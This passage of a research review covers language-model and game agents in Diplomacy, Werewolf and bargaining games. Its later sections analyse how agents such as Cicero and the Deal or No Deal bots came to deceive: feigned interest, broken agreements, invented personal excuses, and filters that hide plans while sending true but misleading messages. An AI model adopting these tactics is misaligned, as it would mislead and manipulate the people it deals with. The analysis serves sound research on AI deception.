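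The researchers also trained models to predict from the messages whether a player would gain centres, and the models were right about 61 per cent of the time. The researchers compare this with 50 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. However, their other accuracy figures imply that players gained centres in about 46 per cent of cases, so always guessing "no gain" would be right about 54 per cent of the time. The messages therefore contain some information about who will succeed, but not much.

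None of this shows that the messages caused the gains. Strong players write more and plan better, so they could gain centres even if their messages had no effect. A player's position on the board also affects both the conversation and the result. If France has two armies next to a weakly defended Munich, it has an attack to discuss and can promise Italy something in return. A player with one surrounded army has fewer plans to talk about, and former allies may have stopped replying.

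Li, Ng and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing eventual winners with randomly chosen losers who held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners used the eight tactics a total of about 20 times a year, and losers about 13. The difference was statistically clear for players with four to eight centres, but not for those with three or nine or more.

This comparison is better evidence than the simple correlations because it controls for how many centres each player holds. But two players with five centres can still be in very different positions, such as when one has just captured two and has a loyal ally while the other has just lost three. The comparison also doesn't control for skill. A stronger test would assign tactics at random, for example by having the same agent build rapport in some games and discuss only moves in others.

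### Teaching language models to negotiate like people

Li, Ng and colleagues also tested how closely language models match human negotiation. They took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and asked three models to reply to a player's last message. The models were Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, each with 8 billion parameters, and Magistral, with 24 billion. They then compared how often the models and people used each tactic per sentence.

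Of the three models, Magistral was closest to people and the R1-based model was furthest away, differing most in how often it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts. People also joked, hedged and changed their minds (one wrote, "as long as they die, I'm content"), while the models tended to sound formal and certain.

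Fine-tuning on human messages from phases in which a player went on to gain centres brought the models' use of tactics closer to people's, especially for rapport, compliments and apologies. The changes were modest, with a reported improvement of 2.2 per cent for the R1-based model and 0.7 per cent for Magistral on one measure of distance from human style.

Fine-tuning changed the models' word choice less consistently. The researchers counted words related to emotion, reasoning and credibility for each of the three models, which gave nine results. Six moved closer to the human level and three moved further away, but two of the six improvements were too small to distinguish from chance.

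Selecting turns that came before gains was meant to teach the models effective negotiation, but it has the same problem as the correlations. A player may have gained a centre because of a strong position or an ally's mistake, and the model would still learn to imitate that player's messages. The training template also paired the other player's message with the human reply but left out the board, so the model could learn how successful players word their messages without learning when their proposals make sense.

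In one published example, the fine-tuned R1-based model accepts a plan to take Moscow and St Petersburg and offers, "I will move my army from Belgium to Moscow". No army can make that move in a single turn. Li, Ng and colleagues nevertheless cite the plan as an example of the more explicit commitments that fine-tuning produced.

The researchers did not have the fine-tuned models play full games, so the study shows that the models' style changed but not whether their results did. To test whether fine-tuning on human messages helps a model win, they could give the original and fine-tuned versions the same planner and have each negotiate with people.

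## Language-model agents trained without records of human games

Language models are pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, which covers lying, bargaining and accusation, and very probably the rules of Werewolf. Researchers can therefore train agents without records of human games by having language models play each other and using reinforcement learning to strengthen the strategies that work. This costs less than recording 6,000 hours of speech and doesn't require anyone's private messages. It is much less clear whether the resulting agents can deal with people, because most tests pit them against other language models.

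Four recent systems for social deduction games were trained without records of human games. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite an agent's messages to give them more influence over the next speaker. *CaM-Wolf*, built by some of the same researchers, learns to infer roles from evidence. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on the final result of each game.

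| System | Games used in training | Main reward | Games with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | 500 generated logs each of Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf | Change in the next speaker's likely reply | Yes, 16 volunteers |
| *CaM-Wolf* | 500 generated logs of Werewolf | Correct roles, supported by evidence | Yes, 16 volunteers |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | New games of One Night Werewolf, Werewolf and Avalon between models | Correct roles and influence on votes | No |
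| He, Li and colleagues | 292 games won by other models, then new games of Werewolves, Undercover and Insider | Win or loss | No |

### The human data that remains

None of these systems trains on a corpus of human games, but all of them depend on human data because they start with a language model trained on text that people wrote. That text may well include strategy guides and Werewolf games played by people on internet forums, and the model can already produce a plausible false alibi. DORA, by contrast, learned Diplomacy only from its own games.

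The training method also holds on to this knowledge. All four systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same situation. Each attempt gets an advantage:

A = (R − μ)/σ

Here R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an agent plays the same starting position eight times and wins three, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The advantage is about 1.3 for each win and −0.8 for each loss. Training makes the agent's words and actions in the won games more likely and those in the lost games less likely. If the agent wins or loses all eight, the advantages are zero and it learns nothing from those games.

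GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, much as piKL penalises an agent for moving away from human play. The reference is a language model, so the penalty helps preserve readable English and general habits of conversation. It preserves the conventions of experienced Werewolf players only if the reference model had already learned them from its training text.

### Learning from wins and losses

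He, Li and colleagues mainly trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It first imitated turns from games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B had won. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B controlled one player, frozen copies of itself controlled that player's teammates, and Gemma-3-27B controlled the other side. They then tested Qwen3-4B on the three training games and three others, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. In these tests, it controlled a whole team against Gemma.

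| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in the training games | Wins in the other games |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With strategy notes written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitating winning turns | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Training a model to imitate other models hardly improved its play in unfamiliar games, but reinforcement learning did. In Werewolf, the model trained this way had learned to coordinate. Its Seers revealed their findings more often, and all the villagers voted for the same wolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15. They won 36 of those 37 games. Gemma's wolves evidently could do little to counter this, though a human wolf would often claim to be the Seer too.

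The 54.4 per cent figure probably overstates transfer, because the researchers reported the training stage that did best on the unfamiliar games. When they repeated the training, the model won only 38.1 per cent of those games at the same stage, slightly less than before reinforcement learning. Ten runs of a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8 per cent, so a gain of about six percentage points may be more typical.

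Longer training made the problem worse. After 240 updates instead of 180, the main model won 85.6 per cent of the training games but 44.7 per cent of the other games. In Chameleon, where one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word, it sometimes said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed its own clue.

The benefits were also smaller in less similar games. Across 17 competitive games, the trained 4-billion-parameter model reached about the same rating as GPT-4o, but the improvement came from games with hidden roles. Two other sizes of Qwen3 also improved at bargaining, but no size improved significantly at bluffing games or at the games the researchers call social strategy. The training also changed how the model misled people in simulated conversations outside the games.

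Pure self-play did worse than this mixture of frozen teammates and a fixed opponent. When one model controlled both teams, it reached 42.8 per cent on the unfamiliar games after 40 updates. Training collapsed around the 90th update, and the model began generating text until it hit the length limit.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had much less success using only wins and losses as the reward. In their Werewolf training, the model's win rate peaked at about 88 per cent but ended at about 38 per cent. In Avalon, it rose from about 23 to 39 per cent, with large swings. They attribute these problems to the reward, which gives the same credit to all of a player's actions in a game.

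Avalon's Assassin was an exception. When the model always played this role, its results improved steadily, probably because the role depends so heavily on one decision, the final guess at Merlin's identity. The trained Assassin mostly gave short, agreeable replies during the missions and concentrated its effort on the guess.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. He, Li and colleagues first trained their model to imitate winning turns, which reduced incoherent speech from 17 to 5 per cent, so reinforcement learning may have started from better behaviour. But the studies also used different models, opponents and versions of the games. Running both training methods on the same model, with and without the imitation stage, would show how much that stage matters.

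### Rewarding influence on other players

A more specific reward can judge each message by its effect on the other players. Zhang, Ye and colleagues treat each turn of a conversation as a Stackelberg competition, in which a leader acts first and takes the follower's likely response into account. A large language model drafts the agent's message and lists three replies that it would like from the next speaker and three that it would not. A smaller model, the only part the researchers trained, rewrites the draft. Its reward is:

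R = Σ log P(desired reply) − Σ log P(undesired reply)

Suppose a wolf wants the next player to say that Player 8 seems suspicious, and doesn't want that player to question the wolf's vote. If rewriting the wolf's message doubles the probability of the first reply and halves that of the second, the reward rises by 2 log 2, or about 1.4. The reward doesn't depend on whether the message is true or whether the wolf wins.

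The probabilities come from another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which stands in for the next speaker. During training it receives the next speaker's true role, so the reward reflects how a player in that role would probably respond. The rewriting model doesn't receive this information.

In games among language models, the method raised the win rate of the strongest earlier agent from 38.6 to 44.7 per cent in 500 Werewolf games with mixed groups of agents, and from 57.4 to 61.3 per cent in Avalon. Almost all the benefit came from encouraging desired replies, since a version trained only to prevent undesired ones played no better than the original agent. The trained model also tended to write longer messages.

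The rewriting model also helped GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B, which had not generated any of the training games. The researchers also report better scores in Sotopia, a simulation of everyday social situations such as negotiation. They trained on Sotopia conversations to get those scores, so the result shows that the method works outside Werewolf but does not show that skills learned in Werewolf carry over.

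Influence is useful only if the agent has the right target, since a villager that persuades the others to eliminate the real Seer hurts its own side. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts of untrained models playing the villagers' side. When they told Qwen3-4B to plan its influence on others, its win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When they also told it to keep track of who was probably a wolf, its win rate was 34 per cent.

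The researchers therefore trained the model on both abilities together, rewarding it for identifying hidden roles and for getting other players to vote as it intended. The model controlled every player on the villagers' side in nine-player Werewolf, and its win rate rose from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. The researchers then had nine different models play the wolves for 100 games each. The trained villagers' win rate ranged from 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 per cent against Qwen3-4B.

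This reward did not include winning, but it did include helpful events such as voting out a wolf. The villagers win by removing all the wolves, so the win rate is not fully independent of the reward, although the researchers present it as a separate test.

### Why beating other models is not enough

In these tests, one model usually controls a whole team and a different model controls the other, so players could learn to recognise their teammates by how they write. A villager that trusts everyone who writes like itself would do well against wolves run by another model, but this strategy would be useless among people. Neither study of reinforcement learning in new games rules out this possibility.

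Some evidence suggests that the models respond to each other's wording. He, Li and colleagues found that their model learned to copy earlier speeches almost word for word. After 120 updates, 39 per cent of its speeches on the majority side were near-copies of a teammate's. When it played the hidden side, 45 per cent were near-copies of an opponent's, up from 2 per cent before reinforcement learning. A language model may treat the repetition as agreement, but a person would probably find it odd. The copying apparently helped the model win, but it later declined.

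Deception learned against one model may not work even against another model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate on the hidden side from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma, its training opponent, but the rate stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against. On the majority side, its win rate against Qwen rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent. Working together to find liars may therefore generalise better than lying, at least after training against a single opponent.

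People differ from language models more than the models differ from each other. They get bored, hold grudges, notice hesitation and vote out players they find irritating. Luo and colleagues count a change in the player population as a test of transfer, like a change in the rules. A win rate against other models doesn't test transfer to human players. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also accept that success against language models doesn't establish success against people.

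The paper's human evaluation is hard to interpret. Evaluators read complete games and rated the trained agents higher for strategy and coordination, but the rating for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper attributes the ratings to invited people, but it also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opposing models, so a language model may have given many of the ratings. Because the evaluators didn't play, their ratings also can't show whether the agents could talk a human player into a bad vote.

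### Tests with volunteers

Zhang, Ye and colleagues had 16 volunteers play five games of Werewolf each. Each game had one person and six AI agents. The best version of their agent won 44.1 per cent of its games, and the people won 40.0 per cent. *CaM-Wolf* used the same number of volunteers and games, but with four agents per game and animated characters that spoke aloud. Its agent won 46.8 per cent of its games, and the people won 45.2 per cent.

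With about 80 games in each study, the margin of error on the human win rate is about 11 percentage points either way, so neither result shows whether the agents or the people win more often. The 45.2 per cent figure doesn't match any whole number of wins in 80 games. The researchers may have left some games out or calculated the average differently.

The two studies may not be independent either. Each had ten volunteers who had played Werewolf, four who only knew the rules and two who were new to the game, which suggests that the same people may have taken part in both. Playing against such a group is a much easier test than playing against the veterans who faced Multi-agent KTO.

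The votes are better evidence that the training affected people. Volunteers cast an average of 0.05 votes per game against CaM-Wolf's agent, compared with 0.88 against a basic language-model agent. This suggests that agents can learn to avoid a person's suspicion without any human games. But avoiding one person's suspicion is easier than persuading a group of people. Models held most of the votes in both studies, so an agent could win by convincing other models without convincing the human player.

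### Whether the approach would work in Diplomacy

Social deduction games suit this kind of training because they are short and the rules assign the teams. Full-press Diplomacy games are long and have no assigned teams, and training on them would take far more conversation. He, Li and colleagues used 288 games per update, or about 52,000 games over 180 updates. If seven agents each sent roughly as many messages as Cicero did, the same number of Diplomacy games would produce about 47 million messages, more than three times the number in the WebDiplomacy corpus. Each player's final score would have to serve as the reward for about 130 messages.

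A language model might avoid part of DORA's problem with human conventions, since it may have learned from strategy articles what people mean by a convoy to Switzerland. Training it to win could still push it away from these conventions. Putting one trained agent in each game with six people, as in the Diplodocus tournament, would show whether it had kept enough of them to play well with people.

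### A test built from televised games

Researchers can also use human records to test what models fail to learn from other sources. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WereBench, a benchmark built from more than 100 hours of *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf series. The data covers over 80 games, 48 players and 15 versions of the rules. Annotators matched each speech to its speaker, reconstructed the votes and night actions, and marked the decisive moments.

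At each of these moments, a language model receives the public information and answers multiple-choice questions about what one player should think, say or do. The correct answer is based on what the winning side's most valuable player did. The questions cover inferring roles, choosing a strategy, understanding deception, persuading others and weighing alternatives. In a separate test, the model votes and names the likely opponents, and the researchers compare its vote with the most valuable player's.

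The table shows the scores of five of the 15 models, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Same vote as the player | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 0.50 on the multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as close to random, but each question has nine options, so guessing would score about 0.11. Even the weakest model had learned something relevant from its general training.

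Gemini-2.5-Pro's lead is doubtful because the researchers used it to write the questions and the wrong answers. In the other two tests, where it had no such advantage, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the player's votes more often than Gemini did, and GPT-5 identified opponents more accurately.

The models were better at choosing persuasive statements than at working out what was happening in the game. GPT-5 scored 0.795 on persuasion, but only 0.525 on deception and 0.516 on inferring roles. Not knowing the rules explains little of this, since a reminder of the rules raised GPT-5-nano's multiple-choice score by 5.7 per cent but GPT-5's by only 0.8 per cent.

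Human records could fill this apparent gap, since they show how skilled players read these situations. But Song and colleagues report no score for other experienced players, who might also disagree with the most valuable player fairly often. A winning player can also make a poor choice and be rescued by a teammate. Song and colleagues did not train a model on the games. Fine-tuning a model on some episodes and testing it on others with different players would show whether the records help, and games against people would show whether a better score leads to better play.

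General progress may also close the gap without such training. GPT-5 scored nearly twice as much as GPT-5-nano, and all 15 models are from 2025. Newer models will probably do better, but these results can't show by how much. Success in other kinds of game wouldn't show that the gap had closed. For example, Luo and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-6 Astra has to work out unfamiliar games without instructions, but those games don't require it to detect lies. Even a high score on WereBench would need checking, because the episodes are on YouTube and Bilibili and a newer model may have trained on them.

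### What human records are still used for

Researchers no longer need human games to get a language model to play Werewolf competently. They still train systems such as Multi-agent KTO on human games to teach them experienced players' tactics and ways of speaking. In Diplomacy, human games remain the best-tested source of conventions for cooperating with people.

Records of human games may be more valuable as a source of realistic opponents. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, an ordinary language model predicts how the next player will reply, and the agent learns to influence that prediction. Researchers could first fine-tune the predicting model on the 260,000 human speeches in FanLang-9, so that the agent practised on more humanlike replies. They would have to check that the agent wasn't just exploiting the model's mistakes, because the Diplomacy agents that imitated people were too easily swayed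 by friendly chatter.

Recorded games are an inexpensive way to evaluate agents, and every agent can face the same situations. They work well for testing whether an agent can spot a liar or predict a vote. They can't test persuasion in the same way, because the recorded players have already voted and can't respond to anything new the agent says.

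## Deception and persuasion in the records and in the agents trained on them

Diplomacy players expect their opponents to lie, but only a small share of their messages are lies. Players also mislead each other by leaving things out or by staying friendly until they attack. An agent trained on records of their games can copy these habits, but it can also develop ways of misleading people that it didn't learn from the records.

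### Lies that players marked themselves

The *It Takes Two to Lie* dataset contains 17,289 messages from 12 games. Peskov and colleagues had both senders and recipients mark the messages as truthful or not. *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains a lie detector on the same data, reports that about 4.5 per cent of the messages are lies. That is roughly 780 lies, or 65 per game.

In one game, Russia proposed an alliance to Turkey in the spring of 1901 and then agreed to keep out of the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed both. Russia marked everything else it wrote to Turkey in the published conversation as truthful, including a message two years later in which it apologised for missing a request to withdraw its fleet from the Black Sea and promised to do so that turn. By the fall of 1905, Turkey had no supply centres left and Russia was apologising for having stabbed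 it.

Most of the lies are not about moves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies in this dataset and found that deceptive moves, the category closest to a false promise, made up less than 1.7 per cent of all messages. In another conversation, Italy asks Germany whether they are still friends and claims that all its messages that game were true. Italy's player marked this as a lie. Cicero's intents contain only moves, so they couldn't be used to tell this message from a sincere one.

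Recipients were poor at spotting lies. Peskov and colleagues' best detector used the conversation and the balance of power between the two players, and predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients did. This isn't a high standard, since people recognised few of each other's lies in the later games with Cicero.

If the same rate held in the WebDiplomacy corpus, its 12.9 million messages would include about 580,000 lies. The true number could be quite different, because the players in the study knew researchers would read their messages and had to label each lie as they told it. The rate also leaves out a lot of deception, since Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top players deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

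### What changes before a betrayal

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied deception without asking players to label anything. The study used 249 games with about 145,000 messages from two online platforms, and identified alliances from the players' orders. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other's units repeatedly over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion.

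The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar point in the game. Length matters because a friendship two seasons old had a 35 per cent chance of ending, compared with 23 per cent for one of ten seasons or more. They then compared only the messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating.

Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the matched friendships. Niculae and colleagues suggest that they were overcompensating for what they were about to do. Betrayers also used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims. As the attack approached, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests.

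These signals are too weak to be much use to a player. A classifier that used them to tell friendships that would break from lasting ones was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing "lasting". A second classifier, which tried to identify the season just before the break, had an F-score of 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every season.

Niculae and colleagues compared their classifier only with players who had failed to see a betrayal coming, which guaranteed their finding that the classifier anticipated betrayal better than the players did. A player who became suspicious and stopped supporting an ally in time wouldn't appear in the data as a victim. The comparison therefore can't show how well Diplomacy players detect betrayal in general.

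A model that imitates these messages may learn to write cheerfully and vaguely when the position favours an attack on the recipient. Such messages need not contain a false statement, so removing every marked lie from the training data wouldn't stop the model from learning to write them.

### Three ways an agent can come to deceive

An agent can deceive by imitating what people say. An imitation model might promise support because people in that position often do, whether or not the agent will provide it. The model has learned which sentence usually comes next and may have no access to the agent's plans.

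An agent can also deceive because deception improves its score, even if the people in the records were honest. If false or misleading messages lead to better scores, reinforcement learning will make them more common, and a planner that compares messages by their expected results will choose them more often.

The remaining possibility is that the agent drops its plan. It accurately states what it plans to do, but finds something better before the turn ends and does that instead. The message was sincere when sent, but it leaves the recipient as badly off as a lie would.

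These causes need different remedies. Better labels or cleaner data may reduce the deception an agent copies from the records, but they won't help if the reward favours deception. An agent that drops its plans needs a reason to keep its promises, or at least a way to retract them.

Announcing a plan and later dropping it isn't deception if deception requires the sender to know that the message is false, or to have no plan to act on it. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception more broadly, as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. By this definition, an agent that regularly gains by dropping its announced plans could count as deceptive even if every announcement was accurate at the time. Part of the dispute over Cicero comes from this difference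 in definitions.

### Feigned interest in a bargaining game

*Deal or No Deal?* is a good case for studying reward because its agents were first trained on human dialogues in which, according to Lewis and colleagues, people were generally honest. The dataset contains 5,808 dialogues between crowd workers, who earned 15 cents per dialogue plus 5 cents for a maximal score. Each dialogue became two training examples, one from each participant's perspective.

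In the first stage, a model learned by imitation to predict both people's words from one side's item values, and then to predict the final split. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. One copy of the model negotiated 4,086 times with another copy that stayed fixed, and learned from its score each time. The researchers kept the partner fixed because updating both copies made their messages drift away from human language. They also did one imitation update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. Even so, the model became slightly worse at predicting what people write, and its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this could reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English.

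The researchers also added planning during the conversation. The agent generated ten possible messages, simulated five ways the rest of the negotiation might go after each, and sent the message with the highest average score. Suppose accepting an offer is worth 5 points, while a counteroffer leads to simulated scores of 8, 8, 7, 0 and 7. The counteroffer averages 6, so the agent sends it, despite the risk of getting nothing. (The actual calculation also allows for uncertainty about whether both sides will enter the same deal.)

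Lewis and colleagues found many cases where their agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later conceded it. In one example, there are four books, two hats and a ball. The agent values each hat at 5 points and everything else at zero. It opens by asking for the books and hats and offering the human the ball. When the human refuses, the agent says that it needs the hats and the human can have the rest. The human accepts, and the agent gets all 10 possible points.

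The agent says nothing literally false here. It never claims to value the books, but asking for them makes giving them up look like a sacrifice. Lewis and colleagues write that the agents learned to deceive without explicit human design, by trying to achieve their goals. This is plausible, since an agent loses nothing by demanding a worthless item and may get a better deal.

The evidence that reward caused the behaviour is incomplete, though. Lewis and colleagues don't report how many of these cases there were, or compare their frequency with that in the human dialogues or the imitation model's. The human negotiators may well have made similar opening demands. Since the data is public, researchers could count how often people and imitation agents ask for items worth nothing to them, and check whether training for reward raised the rate.

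The agent with both reinforcement learning and planning had another habit, which is easier to trace to reward. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which human partners found frustrating. In the human dialogues, "I agree" tends to come at the end, and the other person rarely keeps negotiating after it. The simulated partner had learned this pattern, so opening with those words made the agent's counteroffer look more likely to succeed.

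The table shows average scores out of 10, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Its score against the imitation agent | Its score against people | People's score against it | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

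The agent with both methods did far better than the imitation agent against the simulated partner, but no better against people. It often repeated the same demand in different words, and many people preferred to get nothing rather than give in. It still outscored its human partners because it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1 in the deals they reached. The tactics it learned from reward against an imitation model evidently worked less well on people, who can walk away out of annoyance.

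The researchers themselves also deceived the workers by telling them that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realise that they were negotiating with agents.

### What Meta claimed about Cicero

Cicero's planner picks one set of orders for the current turn, and the dialogue model receives those orders when it writes a message. Bakhtin and colleagues say this design maximises Cicero's honesty and ability to coordinate but risks revealing its plans to someone who could exploit them. They also used the lie score to keep suspicious turns out of the intent model's training data. They concluded that they had controlled the dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Mike Lewis, one of the developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

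The design supports only a narrow version of these claims. It connects messages to the orders for the current turn. For later turns, the intent contains moves predicted by a model that imitates people, because planning ahead would have taken longer and the future position was too uncertain to justify it. If Cicero promises to help Italy next year, the promise is based on a prediction of what a human player would do, not on Cicero's own plan. The intent also contains no reasons, feelings or personal facts, so it can't ensure that Cicero's statements about them are honest.

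The description of Cicero as "helpful" also needs qualifying. Cicero asks the other player for whichever of their likely moves would help Cicero most. Some of those moves also benefit the other player, so the proposal will often suit both sides, but Cicero does not choose it for that player's benefit.

The main paper gives no rate of false statements or broken promises in the league games, so "largely honest" is better read as a description of how the researchers designed Cicero than as a measured result. They acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

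### The messages in dispute

Park and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They report several kinds of example, which don't all have the same cause.

In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

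That argument is weaker for Cicero than it would be for a person, who normally still has a newly agreed attack in mind when writing the next message. Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message, so it could have planned the attack while writing to Germany, dropped it while writing to England and returned to it later. The order of the messages can't rule this out. If the invasion was meant for a later turn, Cicero may not have had a plan for it at all, only a prediction from the imitation model.

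Copying seems the more likely explanation. The dialogue model's input includes all of the player's conversations, so it would have included the agreement with Germany. People who have secretly agreed to attack a neighbour often reassure that neighbour, and the model learned from their messages. The intent did little to constrain the promise to help if someone invaded, because that promise was not an order for the current turn. The check for contradictions might have caught the message, but it missed about a third of contradictions when tested.

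Reward may have played a smaller part. Cicero's self-play contained no dialogue, so Cicero did not learn which lies work through reinforcement learning. However, one of its message filters compares candidate messages by their effect on its expected score, and a message reassuring England could have ranked well.

Park and colleagues add that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The deception may have helped, but one game isn't enough to separate the effect of these messages from that of Cicero's planning.

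Other examples are better explained by a change of plan. As France, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite an earlier non-aggression agreement. In both games, Cicero may have made the agreement with no plan to attack, then found that attacking had become worthwhile. In any ordinary sense of the words, these examples still contradict the claim that it would never intentionally backstab. The planner chose the attack on Russia, and nothing in the design stopped it from attacking an ally.

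Russia's player asked why Cicero had attacked. Cicero answered that, to be honest, it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. This could be accurate, because Cicero's planner does predict other players' moves. But the dialogue model receives only the planned orders, not the calculations behind them, so it had no access to the real reason, and if its answer was true, that was partly luck. It produced the kind of excuse people give after a betrayal.

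The clearest case of copying from human players is unrelated to strategy. After a technical fault kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The dialogue model was known to invent such details because players in the corpus chat about their lives. Cicero would not have chosen this reply for strategic advantage, since its planner considers only how messages affect moves.

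Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust. Under their definition, Cicero's purpose doesn't matter, and the player did form a false belief. Cicero's researchers share responsibility for that belief, because they had chosen not to tell the players about Cicero and a truthful answer would have revealed it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats the charge of premeditated deception as an established fact. The transcripts show that Cicero made false statements and broke agreements, so it was not reliably honest. They don't show that it made a plan to deceive England and carried it out. They also can't show how often Cicero misled people, because Park and colleagues selected their examples and give no rate. Comparing every message with the orders Cicero was planning at the time would settle much of the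 dispute.

### How a message can be true and still mislead

Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to send a fleet to the English Channel and an army from Burgundy into Munich, which belongs to Germany. It tells Germany, "I'm moving to the Channel this turn." This is true, but Germany may conclude that France is busy with England and leave Munich undefended. A check that compares the message with the plan would find nothing wrong.

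A promise can mislead even if it includes the whole plan. When a person says "I'll support you into Munich", the listener takes it as a commitment that will survive small changes in circumstances, not just a prediction. Cicero's message describes only its best plan at that moment, and Cicero may drop that plan for a very small gain in expected score. A listener who knew this would trust the promise much less than its wording would lead them to.

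An honest negotiator who has to break a promise can at least warn the other player. Cicero can send a new message when it changes its plan, but no rule requires it to correct an earlier one. A correction could also weaken Cicero's position, because a warned ally can defend itself.

The filter for strategically bad messages has a related effect. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where it would be foolish to announce that you are about to play rock. Suppose Cicero generates eight messages to Germany while planning the attack on Munich. Three of them mention the army in Burgundy, and Cicero's expected score after sending any of these is 0.18. The other five are vague remarks about friendship or Russia, and the expected score after these is 0.20. The filter applies when the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, so it removes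 the three revealing messages and Cicero sends one of the others.

The remaining messages can all be true. But the filter favors messages that don't mention the attack, and Germany may take a friendly message that leaves out Munich as a sign that Munich is safe. If the filter did this often enough, it would meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception without Cicero lying. The filter is a milder form of the method Lewis and colleagues used for bargaining, since it drops the worst messages instead of always sending the best one.

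Some silence is unavoidable in a game with secret orders, and few Diplomacy players would say they owe an enemy a warning. It would be more reasonable to ask an honest agent to avoid false statements, keep explicit promises and refuse to answer some questions. Cicero's design does something to prevent false statements but little to make the agent keep its promises.

### Persuasion

An agent can persuade without deceiving. In one test game, Cicero was playing France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey also wanted. Turkey's player, one of the researchers, refused to give it up. Cicero replied that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called these targets impossible, Cicero listed the fleet moves that would make Rome vulnerable, and Turkey answered, "hm, you're right". The argument served Cicero's interests, but Turkey could check every move on the board.

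Cicero's friendliness is harder to assess. Experts wrote example opening messages for it to imitate, and in one of them Austria tells Germany, "I always like to see Germany doing well as Austria". An opening like this can build trust before Cicero has any plan to justify that trust. Human players do the same, and one who sent only lists of orders would probably find few allies.

Agents trained by imitation also learn habits, such as apologizing, whose effect depends on sincerity. An apology after a broken promise may help repair an alliance or set up another betrayal. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the example of a player who breaks a commitment and then lies about having typed an order wrong. A model trained on such messages learns the words of an apology without any regret or plan to behave differently, so a player who accepts the apology is misled.

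One way to judge persuasion is to ask whether it would still work if the other person knew how the speaker had chosen it. The argument about Rome passes this test because the moves are equally good whoever suggests them. Feigning interest in the books fails, since giving them up is no concession once the other side knows the agent never wanted them. Many people would still accept it as ordinary haggling. Diplomacy players similarly accept that others will bluff about their plans, but they don't agree to be misled about whether an ally is a person just by playing.

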